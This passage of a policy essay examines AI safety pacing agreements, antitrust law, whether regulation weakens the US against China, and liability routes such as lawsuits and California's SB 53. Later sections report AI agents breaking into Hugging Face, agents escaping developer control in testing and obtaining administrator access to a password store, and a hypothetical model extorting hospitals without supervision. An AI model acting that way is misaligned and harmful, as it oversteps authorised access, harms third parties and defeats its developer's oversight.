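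The US Chamber of Commerce, the business lobby, put the question to antitrust experts from across the political spectrum and published their anonymous answers in November as *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Hardly any wanted Congress to write a special exemption. They disagreed mainly about whether existing law is enough.

Some saw no need to change antitrust law. Several of them thought courts could already tell real safety cooperation from a cartel, and one suggested that a standards organization could coordinate safety work under current law. Another thought the large developers had already shown that they don't put safety first, so the government should regulate them directly.

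**Advance guidance** was the most common answer. A company can describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge the plan. The Federal Trade Commission gives similar advisory opinions. One expert preferred guidance to an exemption because agencies can withdraw guidance when the technology changes. The same expert doubted that the *Professional Engineers* decision lets anyone weigh safety against a loss of competition.

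A business review letter tells a company what the Justice Department plans to do, but it doesn't stop private plaintiffs from suing. If the four companies in *Buist* had obtained one in August, the four subscribers could still have filed their complaint in September, although the letter might have impressed the judge.

A statutory exemption from Congress could stop private suits as well. One proposal, published in Lawfare, is to copy the antitrust exemption for companies that share information about cyberattacks, or to amend existing laws to create safe harbors. Under one existing law, research ventures that register with the government owe only actual damages, not triple, if they lose an antitrust suit. Congress could extend that limit on damages to AI safety work without making the work immune from antitrust suits. One of the Chamber's experts objected that industries have a long history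 of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety, as the makers of steel conduit did.

Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, also oppose an exemption, and call the companies' request for one "a ruse". They think safety talks can take place without one, and offer a structure for the talks until there is "real leadership" in Washington.

If a government agency set the pace by law, the companies would be obeying an order instead of making a deal. This would remove most of the antitrust risk, and the *Buist* plaintiffs say they could accept it. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, wants something similar. He wrote that companies should not write the rules for such an important technology "behind an antitrust waiver".

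I think the answer depends on what the companies want to do. Sharing warnings and running common tests need quick guidance at most. But an agreement on how fast to develop AI affects everyone who uses AI or could be harmed by it, and the companies have no mandate to decide that for them. Congress could give an agency that power, but companies may need to slow down before Congress acts, and Trump opposes strict regulation. A defensible stopgap would be an antitrust exemption that expires after a year or two, covers only safety measures, and lets the government observe every meeting.

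### Does pacing protect the leaders?

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow down. Companies in that position have an obvious motive to keep things as they are. Sacks made the same accusation, as did Gomez, who competes with the companies that would write the standards.

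The cartel accusation fits some forms of pacing better than others. Suppose a follower is six months behind the leader, and a rule cuts everyone's speed in half. The follower now needs a year to reach the leader's current position, so the leader's advantage lasts twice as long. Under a fixed capability limit, by contrast, the leader has to stop at the limit while the follower catches up. A waiting period for models that advance the frontier, like Anthropic's, also restricts only the companies in front.

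Fixed costs favor the largest companies, as they do with certification. If crossing a limit requires years of safety research, only the richest companies may be able to cross it. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by applying the rules only to developers whose training spending exceeds a high threshold.

Slowing down together might also save all of the companies money, because training a frontier model is extremely expensive and a company that knows its rivals are waiting can wait too. These savings don't show that the safety concerns are insincere. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms slow down purely to protect their profits from a disaster, and the public is safer as a result. But customers would lose if the danger were small, and the companies are poor judges of how large it is.

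Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day it announced the waiting period and the delayed model, Parekh reports. This suggests that investors didn't object to the slowdown, but one morning's trading is weak evidence, especially after the recent turbulence in AI stocks.

A better test is whether a company supports rules that would hurt it. Amodei's second essay does fairly well on this test. It says a federal law should mainly be a floor, states should be free to go further in most areas, and complying with the law should not protect a company from being sued for harm. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei on preemption and liability, but regards Anthropic's safety practices as "woefully inadequate". A company that only wanted protection would have little reason to support stricter state laws and exposure to lawsuits. The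 redactions in METR's report count somewhat against Anthropic. The company says it removed information that could help other developers move faster, which may be true, but outsiders have to take its word for it.

### American and Chinese developers

Chinese companies are largely absent from these efforts. The members of the Frontier Model Forum named above are all American. Amodei's second step covers only companies in democratic countries and leaves dealings with China to governments. Berkowitz observed in September that nobody in China was publicly having a similar change of heart.

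The Financial Times reported in January 2024 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere had taken part in private talks on AI safety in Geneva in 2023 with Chinese experts from universities and state-backed institutions. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, Zhipu AI, the Chinese developer now called Z.ai, signed the same voluntary safety commitments as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The companies promised to define the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that level. Each company set its own thresholds, and nobody could penalize a company for ignoring them.

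Open weights provide another link between American and Chinese developers. American researchers can download a Chinese model and test it without asking permission, as CAISI did with Kimi K3, and tell its developer about any flaws they find. Chinese researchers can't do the same with closed American models. As a modest first joint project, American and Chinese developers could therefore warn each other about prompts that defeat their safeguards, as the members of the Frontier Model Forum already do. The warnings would need to leave out technical details that reveal how to build a stronger model, and American companies would have to check them against export controls. But neither side would have to slow down, and both would benefit from learning about attacks that work on models from both countries.

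## Does regulating its own firms weaken a country against its rivals?

The competitiveness argument holds only if rules burden a country's firms enough to help a rival. Most AI rules are too new to test this. But the United States sued several of its leading technology firms between the 1940s and the 1980s, while Japanese companies were catching up in some of the same industries. Economists have since measured how some of those cases affected invention.

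The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank with large technology companies among its donors, thinks antitrust action against RCA, AT&T and IBM did considerable harm. Its *America Needs Big Tech to Beat Big China* describes how the three companies declined afterwards while foreign firms took over their markets. Sitaraman (2020), in *The National Security Case for Breaking Up Big Tech*, argues instead that break-ups would make the United States more inventive and harder for China to pressure. Ellis and Frederick (2022) reach a similar conclusion in *Big Tech's National Security Red Herring*, written for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank that is usually unsympathetic to regulation.

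### Bell Labs and the transistor

In 1949 the Justice Department sued to separate AT&T, the telephone monopoly, from Western Electric, the subsidiary that made its equipment. The Defense Department took AT&T's side. Bell Labs, the company's research arm, had helped invent the Allies' radar in the Second World War and later worked on nuclear weapons. The suit stalled during the Korean War, and in 1954 the secretary of defense, Charles Wilson, supported AT&T with a memorandum saying that splitting off Western Electric would be "contrary to the vital interests of our nation".

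AT&T was effectively a national champion. A 1956 consent decree (a settlement with the force of a court order) left the company intact but required it to license its 7,820 existing patents for free and stay out of other industries.

Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, measured how much other companies built on those patents by counting citations, since a new patent has to cite the earlier ones it builds on. They compared 4,533 Bell patents with about 70,000 others from the same years and technologies that other inventors had cited equally often before the lawsuit. The two groups continued to be cited at similar rates until 1954. Over the first five years after that, citations to the Bell patents were 17% higher than they would otherwise have been. The increase was 32% among start-ups and individual inventors, and only about 6% among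 large, old companies.

None of the increase was in telephone equipment, the industry the lawsuit was about. AT&T's local companies kept buying from Western Electric and refused to connect anyone else's telephones, so free patents were of little use to a competitor. The Defense Department had protected the arrangement that kept competitors out.

ITIF objects that Bell's transistor licenses helped foreign companies such as Siemens and Ericsson. Foreign companies did benefit. From 1952, four years before the decree, any company could buy a license and a training course for $25,000. Sony, then a struggling young company, bought a license and had an international hit with a pocket radio by 1957. *Fostering the Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies* (Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger, 2021) finds a jump in patents building on the transistor after the licensing began. But the transistor also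 helped Texas Instruments grow, and Gordon Moore, a founder of Intel, said the antitrust suit had allowed the American commercial chip industry "to really get started".

It is less clear whether antitrust deserves the credit for those licenses. Some observers thought AT&T was trying to appease the government. Langlois (2024), in *Memes and Myths of Antitrust*, replies that AT&T bought so much electronic equipment that it stood to gain from its suppliers' improvements, and that the 1956 decree only formalized what the company was already doing. His argument is fairly convincing for the transistor but less so for the other patents, because AT&T had been charging royalties of 1% to 6%, and citations rose sharply only after the company had proposed compulsory licensing.

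### Copiers and televisions

The Xerox case supports ITIF's argument better than ITIF's own examples do. In the early 1970s, Xerox had about 95% of the American market for plain-paper copiers and more than 2,000 patents, which it refused to license to competitors. The Federal Trade Commission accused it of monopolization, and in a 1975 settlement Xerox agreed to license all the patents, at home and abroad, for little or nothing.

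*Antitrust and (Foreign) Innovation* (Mamrak, 2023) compares technologies in which Xerox had owned many of the patents with related ones in which it had owned few. The decree led other companies to file about 160 more US patent applications a year, with almost all of the increase coming from established Japanese firms with experience in copiers. The effect on American firms was close to zero, and Xerox itself filed 16 to 30 fewer applications a year. American customers gained because the Japanese companies sold smaller, cheaper machines, but a government that cared only about relative gains would still have regretted the case.

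RCA's case is similar, but the evidence is weaker. The US government encouraged the company's creation after the First World War to keep radio technology in American hands. By the mid-1950s, RCA collected roughly three quarters of US television patent royalties. A 1958 consent decree put its color television patents into a pool that manufacturers could use for free if they contributed their own. Time reported that at least 12,000 other patents became free to everyone. According to Television Digest (1958), the decree also barred RCA from licensing patents on the understanding that the licensee would limit imports or exports.

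In ITIF's account, the new competition came from Japan, not from other American companies. Japanese manufacturers relied on RCA's technology, and by 1974 imports made up more than half of the American consumer electronics market. But those manufacturers had started with cheap black-and-white and portable sets, where low production costs mattered more than color patents. RCA meanwhile spent its money on a publishing house, car rental, frozen food and a disastrous attempt at computers. The free pool of color patents was also meant for American producers. The decree may have done most of its harm indirectly, by giving RCA a reason to replace its lost domestic royalties with licensing income from abroad.

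### IBM and the break-up of AT&T

The Justice Department sued IBM in January 1969 and asked the court to break it up. The trial alone lasted six years, and the department dropped the case in January 1982 without winning anything.

In *Tech Dominance and the Policeman at the Elbow*, Wu (2020) argues that the case against IBM worked anyway. IBM used to sell its computers and software as one package, which left almost no room for independent software companies. In December 1968, with a lawsuit looming, it announced that it would change this. Langlois, quoting one of the engineers involved, answers that IBM's managers also wanted the change for competitive reasons, and on this account the legal threat only made it happen sooner.

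Both sides agree that the lawsuit made IBM timid. Wu cites reports that lawyers kept employees from discussing the company's market share, and that developers could not buy a competitor's machine to see how it worked. ITIF concludes that the United States lost out, but the companies that overtook IBM in personal computers and software, such as Microsoft, Intel, Compaq and Dell, were American. IBM's caution probably hurt the company much more than the country.

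AT&T did lose its second case. The Defense Department again wanted the government to settle, but William Baxter, who ran the case at the Justice Department, insisted on a break-up. On January 1, 1984, the local telephone companies became independent and could buy their equipment from anyone. Western Electric's share of their purchases fell from 92% in 1982 to 58% in 1986.

*The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022) compares technologies in which AT&T had been active with similar ones in which it had not. After the break-up, inventors living in the United States filed 19% more patents in the affected technologies (margin of error 7% to 31%), or about 1,065 more a year. AT&T and its successor companies filed 24% fewer patents, but produced no fewer top inventions.

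These figures leave out inventors abroad, so we can't tell from them whether foreign companies gained even more. ITIF is right that foreign firms came to dominate the world market for telephone equipment, while Western Electric's successor, Lucent, collapsed, so a country can get more inventions out of a break-up and still lose its biggest manufacturer.

| Case | What the evidence favors |
|---|---|
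| Bell Labs, 1956 | Enforcement helped American invention outside telephone equipment |
| RCA, 1958 | ITIF may be partly right, but the decree was one cause among several |
| IBM, 1969–1982 | Little sign that the country lost, since the main winners were American |
| Xerox, 1975 | ITIF's fear was justified |
| AT&T, 1984 | Enforcement helped American invention, but ITIF is right about the fate of the company |

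The cases differ partly in who was ready to use the patents the government opened up. Many of Bell's patents were useful in young industries full of American start-ups, whereas the strongest potential entrants in copiers were Japanese.

Chinese AI developers are only months behind American ones, so an order forcing OpenAI to license its best model to anyone would probably help foreign rivals, as the Xerox decree did. An order forcing Apple to allow other app stores on the iPhone would help Chinese developers much less. Lawmakers can also exclude foreign rivals from a remedy. Ellis and Frederick point out that the main 2022 bill against self-preferencing by large platforms excluded companies controlled by the Chinese government from its protections.

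### Are large firms good champions?

ITIF argues for protecting the largest US technology companies because of their research budgets. In 2021, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Apple together spent more on research and development than the top 81 Chinese-owned companies combined. ITIF expects the national debt to keep Washington from matching Chinese subsidies, so it believes only these companies can fund the competition with China.

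Ellis and Frederick answer that we can't tell from the size of a company's budget how it will spend the money. They cite the economist Kenneth Arrow, who explained in 1962 that a dominant firm gains less from an invention than a newcomer does, because the new product replaces the firm's existing sales. AT&T, for example, withheld an engineer's telephone answering machine for more than 20 years because it feared that people would make fewer calls.

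They also deny that these firms are on America's side the way Huawei is on China's. Apple assembles most of its products in China, and in 2016 it reportedly signed an agreement worth about $275 billion to help develop the country's economy and technology. Sitaraman describes similar ties at Google, Microsoft and Amazon. He argues that in an industry of many smaller firms, at least some would do without the Chinese market, and Beijing would have less leverage. He concedes that small firms with thin profits might need Chinese customers even more, but thinks the giants' behavior is evidence against this.

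Both essays came out before ChatGPT, and their point about ties to China now fits Apple or Nvidia better than OpenAI or Anthropic, which don't offer their chatbots in China. The prediction that newcomers would do the inventing has held up well, since OpenAI and Anthropic both started small. But they grew on billions of dollars from Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which supports ITIF's position. A break-up that took away Google's advertising profits would also take away money that now pays for training Gemini, though one that separated two businesses with little to do with AI wouldn't necessarily affect the race much.

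### What Europe's privacy law did

Antitrust cases target one company at a time, while most regulation applies to a whole industry. The best-studied recent example in technology is the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has restricted how companies collect and use personal data since May 2018.

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. After the GDPR took effect in 2018, about a third of the apps disappeared and the number of new ones fell by half. The paper estimates that consumers will eventually get about a third less benefit from apps, not counting any gain in privacy. The estimated effect is large, but the study mostly compares the store before and after the law, so it can't rule out that other changes in 2018 contributed.

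The GDPR applies to anyone who offers an app to Europeans, including developers in California and Shenzhen. A law can eliminate many apps without putting a country's own developers at a disadvantage to foreign ones in its home market.

*The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2021) bears more directly on rivalry because it compares Europe with the United States. In early estimates, European start-ups got about 18% fewer investment deals relative to American ones, and the average deal was about 40% smaller. The comparison covers only the first months and can't distinguish a slump in European funding from a boom in American funding. It still counts against Abiri's claim that investment flows toward regulated markets.

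Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, found that websites cut their use of outside technology providers by 15% in the week after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect. Small providers lost the most, and Google's relative position improved. The law therefore left Google with less competition, even though many people saw it as aimed at Big Tech.

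*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) found that two years after the GDPR took effect, European firms stored 26% less data than comparable American firms and did 15% less computing. Reducing stored data may be the purpose of a privacy law, but this result matters more for AI because developers need data to train models.

### Does regulation discourage invention, or cause it?

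French companies take on many extra duties under labor law once they have 50 employees. Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen (2023), in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, use this threshold to study how regulation affects innovation. A company with 49 employees has a reason not to invent something that would make it grow, and companies just below the threshold do innovate less. Their innovation also increases less when demand for their products rises. The rules act like a tax of about 2.5% on profits and reduce innovation in France by 5% to 6%.

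A frontier developer won't stay tiny to escape a testing rule, but it could keep a model just under the threshold in an AI law, which is usually set by the amount of computing used in training. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) addresses a version of this problem, in which a company takes a model from below the threshold and improves it with a lot of further training. The paper proposes counting any further training that uses more than 15% of the original computing. For a model at the American threshold, that much training would cost over $15 million, so the change would not affect small companies and university labs.

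The opposite view is the Porter hypothesis. In 1995, Michael Porter and Claas van der Linde argued that well-designed environmental rules can lead companies to inventions that cover some or all of the cost of complying. Abiri applies this idea to AI, arguing that clear rules can speed up development by reducing uncertainty.

Tests of the hypothesis support a weak version of it. *Environmental Regulation and Innovation* (Jaffe and Palmer, 1997) found that American industries spent more on research after their pollution-control costs rose, but didn't get noticeably more patents. *Environmental Policy and Directed Technological Change* (Calel and Dechezleprêtre, 2016) compared companies in the European carbon market with similar companies outside it. Companies in the market patented up to 10% more low-carbon technology, without patenting less of other technologies.

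Neither study shows that the rules made companies better off, so neither establishes the strong version of the hypothesis. In a research review that Abiri cites, Dechezleprêtre and Sato conclude that environmental rules have generally had small effects on competitiveness. By analogy, a law that requires safety tests would probably lead to better safety tests, but it is much less likely to make American models more capable than they would otherwise have been.

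Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, thinks people blame regulation for too much. In *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024), Bradford attributes Europe's shortage of large technology companies to other weaknesses: a market divided by language and national law, too little venture capital, bankruptcy laws that punish failed founders, and less success in attracting skilled immigrants. The timing supports this, since Google, Amazon and Facebook were far ahead of any European competitor long before the GDPR took effect in 2018. But Bradford's explanation doesn't refute the newer findings about investment and apps, because Europe had the same weaknesses before and after the GDPR.

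### What AI rules cost developers

*Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites two estimates of the cost of complying with the EU's AI Act. Compliance could account for up to 17% of an AI system's total cost, or as much as €400,000 for some types of system. The estimates come from earlier studies, dated 2021 and 2024.

The 17% figure is the compliance cost, about €29,000, for a system that costs about €170,000 to develop, if the company developing it doesn't yet meet any of the law's requirements. The percentage doesn't apply to a frontier model, because a model that costs a thousand times as much to develop doesn't need a thousand times as much paperwork.

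Training a model with 10^26 operations, the scale at which some American rules have applied, costs around $100 million. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cites projections that a single large training run will cost more than $1 billion by 2027. A required expense of €400,000 would be about 0.5% of $100 million and 0.05% of $1 billion, but 40% of the budget of a start-up with €1 million.

Frontier training costs have also grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. At that rate, a rule that made training 1% more expensive would add as much to a developer's bill as three days of growth, and a 17% increase would add less than seven weeks' worth. The estimates are for ordinary high-risk uses of AI, such as sorting job applications, and a serious safety evaluation of a frontier model would cost more. But it would have to cost tens of millions of dollars to matter much compared with the computing bill.

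For the largest developers, the worry should therefore be that a rule might delay them or keep them from using data and methods that their rivals use, not that it would cost them money.

### China's campaign against its own platforms

China has been hard on its own companies, though people who say that regulation would let China win the AI race seldom mention this. In November 2020, Chinese regulators stopped the stock market debut of Ant Group, the financial affiliate of the online retailer Alibaba, two days before trading was due to start. Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, had just criticized the regulators in a speech. In 2021, regulators fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan ($2.8 billion) for making merchants sell only on its platform. That year, the authorities also ordered app stores to remove the ride-hailing company Didi days after it listed its shares in New York, and banned for-profit tutoring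 in school subjects.

Alibaba's shares lost about four fifths of their value between October 2020 and October 2022, and the Japanese investment group SoftBank said in August 2021 that it would hold back from new investments in China until the rules were clearer. Investment in Chinese start-ups also fell, but nobody can say how much of the fall was due to the regulatory campaign, because China went through strict lockdowns and a property slump in the same years, and the US government was discouraging Americans from investing there.

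Beijing eased off when the economy weakened. In April 2022, during the Shanghai lockdown, the Communist Party's Politburo promised to finish its "rectification" of the platforms and support their healthy development. Regulators fined Ant about 7 billion yuan in July 2023, which largely ended the campaign. In February 2025, Xi Jinping met Ma and other technology founders in public.

This looks like an admission that the campaign was expensive, but it also had an industrial purpose. Abiri cites the legal scholar Angela Zhang, who argued in 2022 that the government was using enforcement to push the platforms away from easy consumer business and toward core technologies, including AI and driverless cars. Alibaba, Tencent and Meituan all build AI models today, and the best Chinese models are less than a year behind the frontier. Perhaps they would be closer without the campaign. But Chinese firms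 stayed this close after much harsher treatment than a reporting requirement, which makes it harder to argue that such a requirement would end the United States' lead.

### China's rules for AI

China also regulates AI directly, and started earlier than most countries. Since 2022, companies have had to file details of their recommendation algorithms with the government. Since August 2023, a chatbot that could influence public opinion has had to pass a security assessment before the Chinese public can use it. Under a 2024 technical standard for this assessment, testers ask the model at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a list of questions it should not answer. Since September 2025, AI-generated content has had to carry labels.

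Abiri is right that Beijing relaxed its 2023 rules before they took effect. The draft made companies responsible for the truth of their training data and gave them three months to retrain a model that had produced forbidden content. The final version requires them to take effective measures to improve the data, drops the deadline, and exempts research and any system that isn't open to the public.

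Even under the softer version of the rules, Baidu could not open its chatbot, Ernie Bot, to everyone until the end of August 2023, more than five months after presenting it in March. Some estimates put the whole gap between Chinese and American models at roughly the same length. By March 2025, regulators had registered 346 generative AI services, so the process had become routine.

Both countries regulate AI, but the burdens are not necessarily equal, because they regulate different things. The Chinese assessments mainly cover what a chatbot says to the public, especially about politics, and a developer can keep training its next model while it waits. American proposals more often address whether a model could help someone build a weapon or could escape its developer's control. A rule of that kind could slow research in a way that the Chinese rules don't if it kept a company from training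 a model or using it internally. A safety test before public release would leave research about as free as it is in China.

### Which rules are cheap?

The table ranks types of rules by how much they are likely to set back a country's frontier developers or its wider AI industry. The ranking is a judgement based on the evidence above, most of which comes from other industries.

| Kind of rule | Likely setback | Reason |
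|---|---|---|
| Reporting incidents, publishing test results, labeling | Small | The cost is mostly fixed and tiny next to a training run |
| Testing before release, with a deadline | Small to moderate | The delay is known in advance and research can continue |
| Approval before release, with no deadline | Large | A model can be out of date before anyone can use it |
| Broad limits on data | Possibly large | European firms stored a quarter less data under the GDPR |
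| Costly duties for small firms | Small for the frontier, large for start-ups | French firms innovated less to avoid such duties |
| Licensing technology to everyone, including foreigners | Large if a rival is ready to use it | Japanese copier makers gained most from Xerox's patents |
| Sudden campaigns with unclear rules | Large | Investors can't tell which company is next |

A rule's effect on competition depends as much on who has to obey it as on what it requires. If the United States required safety tests for every model sold to Americans, DeepSeek and Moonshot would have to pass them too or give up those customers. If it required tests only of companies that train models on American soil, companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic would bear a cost that their Chinese rivals would not. A rule covering every model sold is hard to enforce against one whose weights anyone can download, but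 a government can still apply it to the cloud companies that host the model and the businesses that build it into their products.

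## How can a firm's home country make it answer for harm?

Most of the companies in this dispute are American, so American courts and officials can question their executives, demand their documents and make them pay fines or damages. The four main tools are lawsuits over harm, state laws on frontier developers, audits that companies have promised to undergo, and antitrust law.

To compare the tools, imagine a developer with revenue of $20 billion a year, about the annual rate that OpenAI reported at the end of 2025. It skips a month of security testing and releases a model early, which raises that month's revenue by 5%, or $83 million. Skipping the tests also creates a 10% chance of a disastrous cyberattack, and the disaster happens. A gang tells the model to extort money from a chain of hospitals and leaves it to work without supervision. Nobody dies, but the hospitals lose $2 billion. (A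 real attack in 2024 on Change Healthcare, which processes American medical payments, cost its owner about $3 billion.)

### Suing over harm

The hospitals could sue the developer for negligence. They would have to prove four things:

- **Duty.** The developer had a legal duty to take care not to harm them.
- **Breach.** It took less care than a reasonable company would have.
- **Causation.** Its carelessness led to the attack, and an attack of this kind was foreseeable.
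- **Damage.** They suffered a loss that the law compensates.

To decide whether a company breached its duty of care, American judges sometimes use a formula that Judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947. Under this formula, a company is careless if it skipped a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of the harm times the size of the harm. The early release was careless by this test, because waiting a month would have cost the developer $83 million in revenue and avoided an expected loss of $200 million (10% of $2 billion).

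Duty and causation would be harder to prove. Many states don't let strangers sue over carelessness that cost them only money. The developer would also blame the gang, and argue that the gang could have done the same with an open-weight model from China. The hospitals could reply that developers run security tests because they expect criminals to misuse their models. But the argument about Chinese models gets stronger as those models improve, which may make American developers harder to sue.

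A plaintiff can win a product-liability case by showing that a defect in the product, such as an unsafe design or a missing warning, caused the harm. Courts have long hesitated to treat software as a product. But in May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product-liability claims to proceed against the chatbot company Character.AI over the suicide of a 14-year-old user. Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle with the family in January 2026, so no jury heard the case.

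### The Section 230 defense

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 keeps courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. If a man libels his neighbor on Facebook, the neighbor can sue him but not Meta. OpenAI has raised this defense too, although it fits chatbots poorly because ChatGPT's answers come from OpenAI's own model and not from another user.

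In the social media cases, which are further along, plaintiffs avoided Section 230 by suing over the design of the platforms instead of the posts on them. They said features such as endless scrolling and constant notifications had addicted children.

Juries ruled against Meta twice in two days in March 2026. In New Mexico, a jury ordered it to pay $375 million for misleading the public about the safety of young users. In Los Angeles, a jury found Meta and YouTube negligent toward a young woman who had used their platforms since childhood, and awarded her $6 million, most of it from Meta. The Los Angeles award was small, but thousands of people had similar claims.

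In August, Meta settled with 47 states about a week into a federal trial. Ortutay (2026), in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, reports that Meta will pay $17 billion, set hard caps on children's daily use, and stop push notifications during school hours. News From The States' *Meta to pay 47 states up to $17.1B* (2026) puts the maximum payment at $17.1 billion, which Holt (2026) rounds up in *Meta will pay up to $18 billion to settle states' lawsuit*. Holt also reports that Meta called on YouTube and TikTok to set time limits for teenagers too.

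The settlement has a drawback if accountability includes having to explain oneself, as in Bovens's definition. Mark Zuckerberg was due to testify, but the deal ended the trial before he could. The states got money and safer products sooner, but gave up the chance to question him in front of a jury.

### The cases against OpenAI

The best-known chatbot case is *Raine v. OpenAI*. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, killed himself in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued that August for negligence, defective design and failure to warn, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI answered that he had misused the product and broken its terms of use, and that ChatGPT had told him more than 100 times to seek help. The company also invoked Section 230. The case appears not to have reached a verdict by early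 December 2026.

Many more families have sued since. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* describes a mother's claim that the chatbot's design led to her daughter's death. Tech Justice Law (2026), an organization that represents plaintiffs, announced three more cases in October, including one about the death of a 15-year-old. Causation will be difficult to prove in all of these cases, because people who confide in a chatbot about suicide are often already in danger.

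State attorneys general have an easier path because, under consumer-protection law, they can win by showing that a company deceived the public, without proving what caused any particular death. On October 14, eight of them sued OpenAI. Their main charge, according to Bernard and Hendrix (2026) in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, is that the company made unfounded claims of safety. Florida had filed a similar case in June. Seven of the eight attorneys general are Republicans, so the White House's campaign against state AI laws hasn't stopped members of the president's own party from suing.

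California's lawsuit against OpenAI over its agents' July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is the closest real case to the hospital example. According to *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026), the state alleges that hundreds of agents took part over about two and a half days, and that OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. OpenAI has also told the state that it lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing. In one case, agents got administrator access to the system that stores OpenAI's passwords.

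California accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's Unfair Competition Law, a general ban on unlawful and deceptive business practices. The complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). OpenAI replies that every major developer has this problem. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes the company's statement that it published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, and warned the affected organizations.

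Part of the dispute is about OpenAI's duty to explain itself. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed the company in September and says he got mostly blog posts, public information and redacted documents. If the case goes ahead, his lawyers can ask a judge to order OpenAI to hand over more. Legislators, journalists and voluntary auditors mostly lack that power, which is a reason to value lawsuits even when the damages are small.

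A nonprofit law group had already sued over the same attack. Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, quotes the suit's central claim, "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents." If courts accept this, developers will struggle to escape liability by arguing that a model acted on its own.

### Do juries judge with hindsight?

Juries know that the disaster happened, which makes it seem more predictable than it was. In a 1995 experiment, the psychologists Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked people whether a city should pay for protection against a flood. Three quarters of those who judged in advance thought a flood too unlikely to justify the expense. Among those told that the flood had occurred, a majority found the city negligent for not paying for the protection.

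A developer could therefore lose a lawsuit over a reasonable decision, and might delay useful models to protect itself. The danger is smaller if the jury can see evidence of what people believed before the disaster, such as internal test results, warnings from employees and the tests that rival companies ran. In the hospital case, a dated memo that put the risk at 10% would help the jury more than any expert's reconstruction. But a company that fears such memos may stop writing them unless a law requires it to keep records.

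### State laws on frontier developers

California's SB 53 has required such records since January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and most of its duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, publish a report with each new model, and protect employees who raise concerns. Bloomberg Government's *What Businesses Need to Know About California’s AI Safety Law* explains that they have 24 hours to report an incident that puts lives in imminent danger and 15 days to report other critical incidents.

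Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* puts the law's fines at up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can seek them. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have set fines of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations. If that computing cost $1 billion, the fines would have been up to $100 million and $300 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024. Winshell's *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (2025) describes how SB 53, which replaced it, also lost its liability provisions after the industry lobbied.

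New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow the same model, but neither takes effect until January 1, 2027. New York gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026), it also lets regulators write detailed rules and raises the maximum fine to $3 million for repeat violations. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* calls the Illinois law, signed in July 2026, the first to require independent safety audits. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), developers must also let employees raise concerns anonymously and give those employees monthly updates on what the company has done.

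SB 53 did not apply to the Hugging Face attack, an early test of the law. According to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), the state said the attack fell below the reporting threshold. Most reportable incidents under SB 53 involve death, injury or a catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt or more than $1 billion in property damage. A break-in that injures nobody and costs a few million dollars usually doesn't count, even if it shows that a company can't control its agents. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and a stronger bill, now thinks California should have kept the stronger one.

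The hospital attack might count, because the model worked without supervision and the loss exceeded $1 billion. The developer's lawyers could object that canceled operations and lost income aren't property damage. If the attack did count, the developer would have to report it, but California could fine the company only if it had broken one of its duties, for example by skipping tests that its published plan had promised. A company that promised less would be safer from fines, which gives every developer a reason to write a vague plan.

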